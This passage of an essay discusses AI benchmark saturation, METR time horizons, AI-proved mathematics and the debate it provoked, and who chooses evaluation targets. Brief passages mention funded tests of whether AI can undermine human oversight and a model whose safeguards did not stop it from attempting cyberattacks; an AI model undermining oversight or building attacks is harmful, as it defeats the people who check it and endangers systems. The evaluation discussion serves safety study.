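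The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work on its own, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success is also not 50% on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

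METR's tasks became too short in early 2026. The estimates for three Claude models show how the uncertainty grew:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

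METR (2026) gave the first estimate as an example of how imprecise the measure is. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks when it tested Opus 4.6, and often had to guess how long they would take a person. When METR tested Mythos Preview, only five of the 228 tasks were very long, according to the newsletter Tokenfeed. If a model completes three of five such tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. On 8 May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The intervals alone could not show whether Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6.

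The scale has other problems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. This changed the doubling rate of horizons by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR's data are therefore better for following a trend than for checking whether a model has passed a fixed limit, such as 16 hours.

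Some people have filled the gap by extrapolating time horizons from a capability index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the difference arises because work inside a company is messier than METR's tasks. Basing a rule on the extrapolated numbers would still be reckless.

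METR published results from a larger set of tasks on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the skills relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that were much longer and tasks that were more open-ended. Some AI capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. One such task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. For now, then, people will probably have to write the replacements for saturated benchmarks themselves.

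### Success for one use, failure for the other

Saturation can be good news when a benchmark measures a skill that society wants. If the benchmark is valid and the top models all score near its ceiling, they may have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. Reading handwritten digits is a solved problem, so nobody needs a harder version of MNIST. If five systems could all detect 98% of diabetic eye disease in scans from many different hospitals, a government could stop paying for the benchmark and spend the money on getting the systems into clinics.

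The same scores could also mean that the test was too easy or too narrow. One check is to try the systems on scans from hospitals and cameras that were not in the benchmark. Another is to have doctors look at the remaining errors. If most of these come from wrong labels, the systems have reached the limit of the test. Such flaws are common. Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 40 had documented problems such as wrong answers, contamination or ambiguous questions.

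Misjudging how long a benchmark for a wanted skill will stay useful is usually a tolerable mistake. The government may fund the benchmark a year too long, or stop too early and start again.

Saturation is a bigger problem for benchmarks of dangerous capabilities, because developers use these benchmarks mainly to rule out danger. Once every new model scores 95%, the scores don't prove that the models are dangerous, but they no longer give developers evidence that the models are safe.

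In April, Anthropic's tests of whether AI can do AI research were already close to the point where they could no longer show a model's limits. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Mythos Preview completed two of the three tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours. Only one task was left that could still show a limit.

A test of a wanted skill can be replaced after it saturates, but a harder test of a dangerous capability has to be ready before the old one saturates. If it isn't, whoever set the capability threshold needs a rule for the meantime. The cautious rule is to assume that a model has crossed the threshold until a harder test shows otherwise. OpenAI took a similar approach to ChatGPT agent's biological risk in July 2025. Such a rule would also give developers a reason to pay for harder tests, because they could avoid the safeguards required above the threshold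 only by showing that their model falls below it. The opposite rule, under which a model is assumed safe until a test shows that it is dangerous, would reward companies for letting their tests saturate.

### Making tests last longer

Fresh questions prevent memorization, so First Proof, a nonprofit that tests AI on research mathematics, uses ten new problems in each round. The problems have known solutions of at most 12 pages. In the October round, 30 experts graded the answers, and the organizers took off points for wrong ones to discourage bluffing. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved nine of the ten problems and that GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best result in that round as six or seven.

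Each of the October problems was solved by at least one system, so First Proof may saturate after three rounds even though nobody could have seen the questions beforehand. New questions postpone saturation only if they are also harder. That makes progress difficult to track, because a change in score may reflect a change in the test's difficulty. Dong and colleagues suggest running a few older models on each new version to put its scores on the same scale as the previous version's. When they split ALE-Bench into an easier and a harder half, rerunning three agents put the halves on the same scale almost as accurately as rerunning every older model.

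Longer tasks can measure more capable models, but they require a lot of skilled work. If METR wanted 20 new tasks of 40 hours each and had three experts attempt every one, it would need 2,400 hours of that work, well over a year for one person. The new tasks might not stay difficult enough for much longer than that. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, they would grow from 16 hours to 64 in a little over a year, and the recent pace may be faster.

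Benchmarks made of unsolved problems seem to leave the most room for models to improve. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all unsolved in August 2026, from a collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with a budget of at most $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and four other AI systems solved none.

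Despite those scores, AI has solved several famous open problems. But companies announce their successes and rarely say how many problems they tried, how much they spent or how much people helped. Adamczewski and Bloom fix all three in advance, so a failure counts as much as a success. Still, a tie at 0% makes four systems as hard to rank as a tie at 100% would, and each problem is of little use as a test once somebody publishes the solution. Mathematicians also disagree about whether their open problems should serve as tests. The method would work badly for dangerous capabilities, since nobody should publish a list of unsolved problems in making weapons.

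Trials with people suit those capabilities better, because an uplift study directly measures what people are worried about. Its results can also hit a ceiling, but if all 40 novices with the model succeed and almost none without it do, no harder test is needed to show that the model is dangerous. A small study can't distinguish a slight effect from none, however. These trials are also too slow and costly to run on every model, so developers still need benchmarks as a first filter.

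Evaluators can also go inside a company to study what AI is doing there, as METR did at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. An assessment like this can't saturate, because it has no fixed set of tasks. But readers can't rerun it as they could a public benchmark, so they have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

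## Does reaching the target deliver what people wanted?

People may be disappointed when AI finally does well on a benchmark, even if the benchmark measures the right ability and still has plenty of hard tasks left. Mathematics in 2026 is the best case to study. AI companies worked on problems that mathematicians had set for themselves, some of them more than a century ago, and solved a great many. An unsolved problem has no answer that could leak into the training data, and a computer can check a proof line by line. These problems therefore avoid most of the usual faults of benchmarks, which makes it easier to see what people gained from the results.

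### What AI proved, and how fast

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, during a wave of results by AI systems and by people who relied heavily on them. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The ranking shows which problems mathematicians discuss most, which isn't quite the same as which matter most.

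The biggest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI described 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Within days it withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. That would be $37,000 to $372,000 for all 372, excluding failed attempts.

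Counterexamples, which can settle a question without explaining much, made up only 21% of these results. djbinder found no support for the idea that AI succeeds mainly by searching for them. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks. They proved a more general statement in Lean, a proof-checking language, and the hypothesis followed from it. A month earlier, Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, had guessed that people and AI would prove it together in about 2050.

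The proof is about 17 million lines of code. Lean users compiled it independently and confirmed that every step is valid, but nobody has yet worked out what the main ideas are. Reading it at one line every two seconds would take about 9,400 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work.

The October results have no practical benefits yet either, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct uses for any of them. One result is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which computers use constantly to process sound and images. The usual method takes a number of steps proportional to n log n, where n is the number of data points. The new one replaces log n with log n raised to the power 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, ignoring constant factors, that saves far less than one step in a billion.

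Aaronson thinks this deserves little weight, because mathematics usually becomes useful later. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. His optimism depends on somebody understanding the papers, though he adds that people could leave that to AI.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, before either of these announcements, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The signatories, who include Tao and Peter Scholze, accept that AI can now solve major problems in many areas. They object to companies using those problems as a benchmark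 because they think this harms both the science and the people who do it.

They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Until recently it was an excellent proxy, because mathematicians could rarely solve a famous problem without finding a new idea. Other people then studied the idea in talks and discussions, simplified it, and eventually put it in a textbook that a student could follow. Some ideas became tools for everyone decades or centuries later.

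AI can break this connection in two ways. A proof may contain a new idea that nobody has extracted, as with the 17 million lines. When companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, they leave the slow part to mathematicians, who may not want to do it. The signatories warn that producing true-or-false answers faster and faster "could destroy fertile ground".

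They also worry about students. Supervisors often choose a problem because a student will learn from working on it, and the answer may be the least important part. A student who gets the answer from a model in an afternoon misses that training.

This is an unusual case of Goodhart's law because nobody needs to have cheated. The AI really did prove the theorems. But proofs worked as a proxy for understanding only while they came from humans, who have to understand something to prove it.

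The declaration explains why the old proxy failed much more convincingly than it shows that any damage resulted. In September there had been almost no time for damage to appear, and the signatories say that AI could enhance and accelerate real understanding. One specialist, the mathematician Roman Sauer, has already had such an experience. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes a favourite technique, which replaces a smooth geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. It appeared in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems he thought could not be further apart. He was stunned, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Within two days he had read the proofs and learned that his own idea applied more widely than he knew.

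### The Leiden Declaration

Three months before the medallists, a group of 16 mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). It came out of a September 2025 conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, by one of the drafters, likewise states that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

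Alper and colleagues complain that companies use particular mathematical tasks to measure how well their commercial products reason in general, a point the medallists leave out. A buyer who reads that a model has proved a famous conjecture may conclude that it will also be good at planning a supply chain, but the proof is not evidence of that.

They also explain why companies are so interested in mathematics. Computers can check formal proofs without human help, so developers get nearly unlimited feedback for training, and they hope that mathematical skill will carry over to other kinds of reasoning. On this account, companies chose mathematics largely because it is easy to score, rather than because society needed more theorems.

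The drafters fear that the same preference will spread to mathematicians. Universities and funders might begin to favour questions that AI can handle over those that experts consider deep. The general worry is that easy-to-score work will crowd out the rest in the models' training, but here it would also affect which research people choose to do. Researchers who can't get the best models, or refuse to use them, would be at a disadvantage in hiring.

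Their recommendations include requiring a person to describe the central arguments in any result obtained automatically. This would directly address the medallists' complaint, but it would delay a result like Alpöge's until somebody could describe its arguments.

### The replies

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the September declaration but didn't sign it. His main reason, given in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), is that mathematicians don't all want the same thing. Some mainly want to understand and solve problems to get there, while others mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. Gowers, who had described this range of attitudes 25 years earlier, is somewhere in the middle and didn't want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues that their temperament was wrong. He also feared that the field would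 split into hostile camps.

Gowers nevertheless gives a good example of what the signatories want to protect. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no nth power is the sum of two others when n is greater than 2 (for positive whole numbers). He began with cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125

7, 19, 37, 61

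12, 18, 24

6, 6

The boy noticed that repeated differences of consecutive nth powers always end in a constant row of n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This got him nowhere with Fermat, so a benchmark would have scored him zero, but when a teacher later covered the subject, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

Gowers has contacts at OpenAI and gets free early access to its models, but the company has never paid him. The success of language models has hurt his work. His group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and the companies got computers to prove theorems without those insights.

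If Gowers is right about the range of attitudes, some mathematicians got what they wanted and others did not. Those who longed to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true found out on 20 November, but those who longed to know why are still waiting. Even a problem-solver may be disappointed, having wanted to solve the problem personally.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well." He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says the standard for understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols, then to numerical methods and computer-assisted proofs. They also accepted the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands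 of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb.

Nguyen points out that mathematicians already build on theorems they don't fully understand, so a formally checked AI proof gives them more to build on. Interpreting such a proof may take a whole community, but this would force people to decide which results are worth the effort. He calls understanding partly a luxury, since a truth can be useful before anyone can explain it. Finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it. Nguyen also thinks it would be a discovery in itself if famous problems turned out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power.

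The longitude comparison works when people want the answer itself. A captain needs the ship's position, and a patient needs an antibiotic that kills the bacteria, whether or not anyone can explain how it does so. The comparison also partly fits the Riemann hypothesis. Many papers prove that a result holds if the hypothesis is true, and all of those results became theorems as soon as it was proved. But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so they valued the answer less than the ideas they had expected to come with it.

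The group-theory comparison is weaker because people wrote each part of the classification and could explain it to others, even though no one person could absorb the whole. No group of people can yet explain the 17 million lines in this way, and Nguyen's argument depends on such a group forming.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, replied to the medallists. He completely agrees that understanding matters more than results, but argues that mathematicians were rewarding the wrong thing long before the AI companies arrived, because departments count papers and citations and appointment committees go through publication lists. He is dissatisfied that 25 of the most influential people in the field came together without asking for any change in those rewards. His criticism seems fair, since a company trying to learn what mathematicians value could have looked at whom they hire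 and concluded that they value theorems.

OpenAI has since moved some way toward its critics' position. On 26 October it published three more results, including a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". To turn that data into understanding, the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organize groups to study the results. The experts recommended a different way of releasing each of the three.

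That comes close to conceding the medallists' main point, since a company that thought a proof was the finished product wouldn't need experts to shepherd it. But it also confirms that the slower work falls to the experts. OpenAI's model found the local smoothing proof on 18 October and the Lean version was ready the next day, while the experts' part may take years. Scholze may not volunteer for it. He says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that he generally avoids reading text written by AI and thinks about his own ideas without using AI.

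### A survey of young mathematicians

The people who would have to do much of this interpreting are now at the start of their careers. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, the MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) anonymously surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

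DeepTech reports that more than three quarters of respondents were losing motivation to do research because AI was advancing so fast. Among those who used AI in their research, over half didn't like using it, yet more than 60% paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 76.3% expected academic jobs to become harder to get.

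The question was whether the probability of staying had changed, not by how much, so a student who went from 95% to 90% counts the same as one who went from 95% to 5%. The answers are therefore not the sure sign of a dying field that Romero (2026) took them to be in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*. They also don't support DeepTech's headline that AI makes 70% of graduate students think of quitting.

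The 268 respondents also weren't a random sample, so the usual margin of error, about 5.5 points on 70%, doesn't apply. The organizers had planned a small questionnaire for their own department, and it spread from there to other universities. People who are upset about AI have more reason to fill in such a form and pass it on. If only half of young mathematicians thought their chances had fallen, but that half was 2.3 times as likely to answer, the result would still be 70%.

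On the other hand, almost all the answers came in before OpenAI's October release, and all came in before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood may well be worse now. The figures also can't show how much of the unhappiness comes from companies using famous problems as a benchmark. A student who fears being unable to compete with AI would be just as afraid if companies had improved their models quietly. The survey is good evidence that many young mathematicians are unhappy, and a reason to count how many leave mathematics over the next few years.

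### More code, but not as much more software

Developers also trained models hard for measurable success in programming. Here too, output has grown faster than the benefits people wanted from it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

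Some of that extra activity may still be useful. Programmers may have put more improvements into each release, or written tools that their employers use but never publish. Releases can also take time to catch up, because someone has to test the software, write the instructions and find customers. But the gap is a reason to be cautious about estimating the benefit of AI from how much code it writes.

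*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the company later reverted didn't rise, which is reassuring about quality, since careless work would probably have led to more reversals.

An unchanged revert rate is weaker evidence that the changes are useful. Developers who have to double their pull requests can split each change into two, and both halves will pass. A feature that nobody needs will also stay in the code because it works. And when the number of changes doubles, the same rate produces twice as many reversals, so a team that used to revert 3 changes out of 100 now reverts 6 out of 200.

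### Measuring understanding and usefulness

Benchmark designers can make existing benchmarks better reflect how important their problems are. For example, *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI uses mathematicians' opinions to sort the unsolved problems in one of its collections into tiers of significance. This discourages companies from seeking credit for solving easy problems. But a solution to a top-tier problem can be as hard to understand as a solution to any other.

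Sometimes a list of solved problems is close to what people wanted. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website of Erdős problems, hoped that modern methods would solve the more obscure ones and leave a core of hard problems that show the limits of our knowledge. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though some had been solved years earlier and the solutions forgotten. Rediscovered proofs and proofs by AI serve Bloom's purpose as well as new human proofs do.

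A test of understanding would have to test people. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want universities to judge mathematicians less by their papers and more by talks, discussion and oral examinations. An examiner can ask why a step is necessary, or what would happen if one assumption were dropped, and somebody who has only memorized the proof will soon get stuck. The same questions could show whether anyone has understood an AI's proof.

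Researchers could measure how much specialists learn from an AI's proof with a study designed like a human uplift study. They would tell 60 specialists that a theorem is true, give half of them the AI's proof and explanation to study for a month, and then set everyone a related problem to solve without AI. If 12 of the 30 who had studied the proof succeeded, against 5 of the other 30, the gain would be 23 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22. That would be barely enough to show an effect, and studying that one proof would take a combined two and a half years of specialists' working time. Many areas of mathematics also have fewer than 60 specialists.

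Testing what readers can do after reading a proof gives better evidence of whether they understood it than measuring the proof's length or asking them to rate its clarity. A company would be tempted to use length or ratings because they are easier to collect, but training a model on either could fail to make its proofs easier to understand. The shortest proof is often harder to follow than a longer one, and a fluent explanation can leave readers feeling that they understand when they don't.

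All of this assumes that the understanding has to be human. Aaronson raises the possibility of leaving it to AI. People willing to do that would need a different test, of whether models that have the proof solve other problems, for instance in physics or engineering, that they couldn't solve without it. This test would be far easier to run, because a developer can give the same model the proof in one trial and withhold it in another. It would measure what Nguyen values but almost nothing of what Scholze values.

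The usefulness of software is easier to measure than understanding, because software has users. If a hospital orders a program to reduce missed appointments, it can introduce the program in a randomly chosen half of its clinics and compare missed appointments between the two groups after six months. It should also count the hours staff spend correcting the program's mistakes. Downloads are a weaker measure, since people download things they never open, and a program made for one hospital may be downloaded only once. Such a trial is too slow for training a model, so developers will keep using coding benchmarks for that, but the hospital can still make its payment depend on how much missed appointments fall.

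## Who chooses the targets, and who could

A hospital can decide what its software has to achieve. Nobody has that authority over general-purpose AI models, and in practice the companies that build them choose most of the scores the public hears about.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark that 11 major developers mentioned when they announced new models in 2025. Seven of the developers are American or European, including Google, OpenAI and Mistral, and four are Chinese, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 231 benchmarks and 139 model releases. It shows what the companies advertise and leaves out model cards, which contain much of what they publish about safety.

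### What developers advertise

The developers share few targets. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in only one release. The most popular benchmark, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics exam, appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16.0%. A buyer comparing two companies' models may find very few scores that both have published.

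Baack and colleagues classify ten of the fifteen most popular benchmarks as testing mathematics, at least in part. Of the other five, three test coding, one tests factual accuracy and one tests whether a model follows instructions. None of the fifteen is about preparing for a pandemic or protecting a power grid. New benchmarks increasingly test AI agents, and all 12 benchmarks of strategic planning in the dataset came out in 2025.

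Developers also decide how to describe a benchmark. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of release announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have used it as evidence of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "cost-efficient intelligence".

Criticism of a benchmark doesn't seem to deter developers from using it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam came after the report.

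About 44% of the benchmark authors worked in industry, 39% in universities and 0.4% in government. Among 2025 benchmarks used by Western developers, the industry share was 64.5%. These figures count people, so a benchmark with hundreds of authors affects them more than one with five. Authors choose the questions, but their power is limited because developers decide whether to advertise the results, and for what purpose. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, was created to study how people can check the work of an AI that knows more than they do. Western companies now advertise their scores on it more than on any other benchmark.

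### Funders, testers and customers

A funder can have a lot of influence with a fairly small budget. In a call for proposals that ran until April 2025, Open Philanthropy offered grants, typically of $200,000 to $5 million, for work on AI evaluation, including new benchmarks for AI agents. It most wanted to test whether AI could do AI research, master unfamiliar competitive environments, undermine human oversight, and carry out cyberattacks. Applicants had to connect their tasks to a plausible route to catastrophe and make them hard enough to resist saturation, which probably meant tasks that would take a leading expert days.

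Testers used benchmarks paid for through Open Philanthropy's earlier call, in 2023, on leading models before release. Open Philanthropy gives the British and American governments' tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 as examples. A private organisation with no public mandate therefore helped decide what two governments tested for, although it published its criteria and the governments were free to use other tests.

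Independent testers choose according to what they want to find out. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives one evaluator's list:

- Can AI do a whole job, with all its messy parts?
- Is it improving in areas where a big economic effect is likely?
- Is the gap between leading and trailing models the same in every field?
- Why do scores on different benchmarks rise together?
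- Can AI do AI research and development?
- Can it learn from repeated attempts at a task?
- How much more can it do if it thinks for longer?
- How well does reinforcement learning carry over to unfamiliar tasks?
- Can it come up with new ideas?

These questions are good for predicting the effects of AI, but they don't list what people want from it. An evaluator who followed them closely might never test whether a model can help distribute protective equipment. The Epoch AI author's favourite example of testing whole jobs is a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. This test should reveal a lot about AI's abilities, even if nobody needs an AI to run a café.

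Customers influence the choice of targets mostly through what they buy. The Remote Labor Index makes this influence unusually direct, because its tasks are real projects from freelancing platforms that somebody wanted done. People then compare the AI's work with a human's. But a benchmark built from past purchases gives the most weight to people with money to spend, and it leaves out anything nobody has yet thought to pay for.

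Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why this market produces too few good benchmarks. In their model, a private producer improves a benchmark only while

α × (added value to society) > added cost

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the value that the producer can collect. Suppose another $500,000 of expert checking would be worth $2 million to buyers, regulators and researchers combined. A producer that can collect 20% of this would earn $400,000, so it won't pay for the checking, although society would be $1.5 million better off if it did.

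They add that the cost will keep rising, because only a small number of experts can write questions that still separate the best models. Their evidence for this scarcity comes from micro1, a platform that supplies such experts and would presumably benefit from more spending on them. The argument about underinvestment doesn't depend on those data. It supports Krier and Wang's case for public money, though it doesn't help decide which benchmarks to fund.

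### What governments have chosen

The United States has an official list of 26 problems it wants AI to help solve, including fusion power, critical minerals, the electricity grid and quantum algorithms. The Department of Energy announced the list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, in February 2026. According to Zhang (2026), in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the department's own national laboratories will try to solve the problems, so the plan doesn't depend on AI companies adopting a new leaderboard.

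Most of the challenges are not yet benchmarks. The nuclear power challenge has numerical goals of deploying reactors at least twice as fast and cutting operating costs by more than half. The goals of the buildings challenge are lower costs and shorter construction times, but it includes no figures. Somebody would still have to choose a baseline, tasks and a scoring rule.

The list also reflects who wrote it. Nine of the 26 titles contain the word "nuclear", and none mentions medicine. The official justification for including buildings, biotechnology and fusion is mainly that the department has suitable laboratories, data and partners. That is a sensible way for a department to choose its work, but a health ministry or a public vote would have produced a very different list.

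The US government also tests models through CAISI, a centre for AI standards inside NIST. NIST reports that CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Developers already advertise their models' abilities in most of these subjects. But CAISI built one of the software tests itself and kept it private, so developers could not have trained on it. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also tested how well Kimi K3, another Chinese model, could develop cyberattacks, and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

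Some official tests cover politics. In 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones. CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* says CAISI did this under a mandate to evaluate foreign AI systems. The test included 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, which would be about 10 and 23 answers out of 190. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that overall, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as the American models.

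CAISI later measured Kimi K2 Thinking's "CCP alignment score" in four languages. NIST reports scores of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the censorship. It reports very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic.

European governments have also had AI models tested on issues that concern them. Cook, writing for the think tank CEPA, reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek's answers about Estonian security and found that they left out key information and included Chinese propaganda. A Swedish government agency paid for a broader study of Chinese models. The European Union relies more on general rules, such as Article 51 of its AI Act, which refers to benchmarks without naming one.

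China regulates the content that AI produces, and CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* finds that these rules also affect answers about other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whichever country the question was about. If CEIAS is right that the rules are the cause, a government with legal power over developers can change a model's behaviour far more reliably than a leaderboard can, and the change affects users who had no say in it.

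An answer that helps a model's standing with one government can therefore hurt it with another. Part of this disagreement is about facts, and an accurate account of a historical event deserves a better score in any country. But CAISI chose questions on which Chinese models were likely to do badly. A test that also covered misleading claims by the American government would be easier for other countries to trust.

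### Letting more people choose

Aspen Digital wants the people who work on a problem to help choose the targets. Its project, Community-Aligned AI Benchmarks, starts with food security because international surveys rank it as the public's greatest concern. The project surveys people who work in food systems around the world about which problems AI should solve, then holds workshops with local groups. AI developers then help turn the answers into tasks. The project has not produced the tasks yet.

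Aspen Digital gives a good reason to take this slower route. Funders have long chosen the indicators in international development. Many countries raised school enrolment to meet global targets, yet well before the pandemic more than half of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries couldn't read a simple text. If parents and teachers had helped choose the indicators, they might have proposed a reading test.

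A survey only records what people already think, whereas a citizens' assembly would bring together randomly chosen people to hear from experts, debate the goals and then rank them. Members wouldn't need to know how to write a benchmark, but they would need to know enough about AI to judge which goals are realistic.

Other groups start with a worldview and build a test around it. *The Flourishing AI Benchmark* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI models' advice fits a Christian understanding of a good life. Most of the team works at Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, and others come from the WinShape Foundation and the Bible charity Biblica. Experts in theology, psychology, ethics and other fields reviewed the questions. The team based its definition of Christianity on the Nicene Creed, which Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant churches share, and left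 out matters those churches disagree on.

The benchmark has 807 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, money and faith. Language models acting as experts grade the open-ended answers. In one example, a user is struggling to forgive a close friend who hurt them. An answer that recommends journaling and therapy scores well under the general rubric. It scores low under the Christian rubric because it treats forgiveness as a way to feel better and never mentions God, scripture or reconciliation.

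All 20 models scored lower under the Christian rubric, with the average falling from 78 to 61. Scores fell by 31 points for faith and 5 for health. Two versions of xAI's Grok led the general ranking with 85 points but tied for eighth place in the Christian ranking with 63. Alibaba's Qwen3 led the Christian ranking with 70. The questions were the same, so the difference came from what the graders considered a good answer.

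Skytland and colleagues are open about their values, as Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask benchmark designers to be. Only specialists and staff at Christian organisations made the choices, though the team would like to involve others later, including pastors and ordinary churchgoers. The paper doesn't report that any developer has used the results. A developer may not need to, because models can already give explicitly Christian answers on request. Skytland and colleagues haven't yet tested how much of the gap would disappear if a user asked for a Christian perspective.

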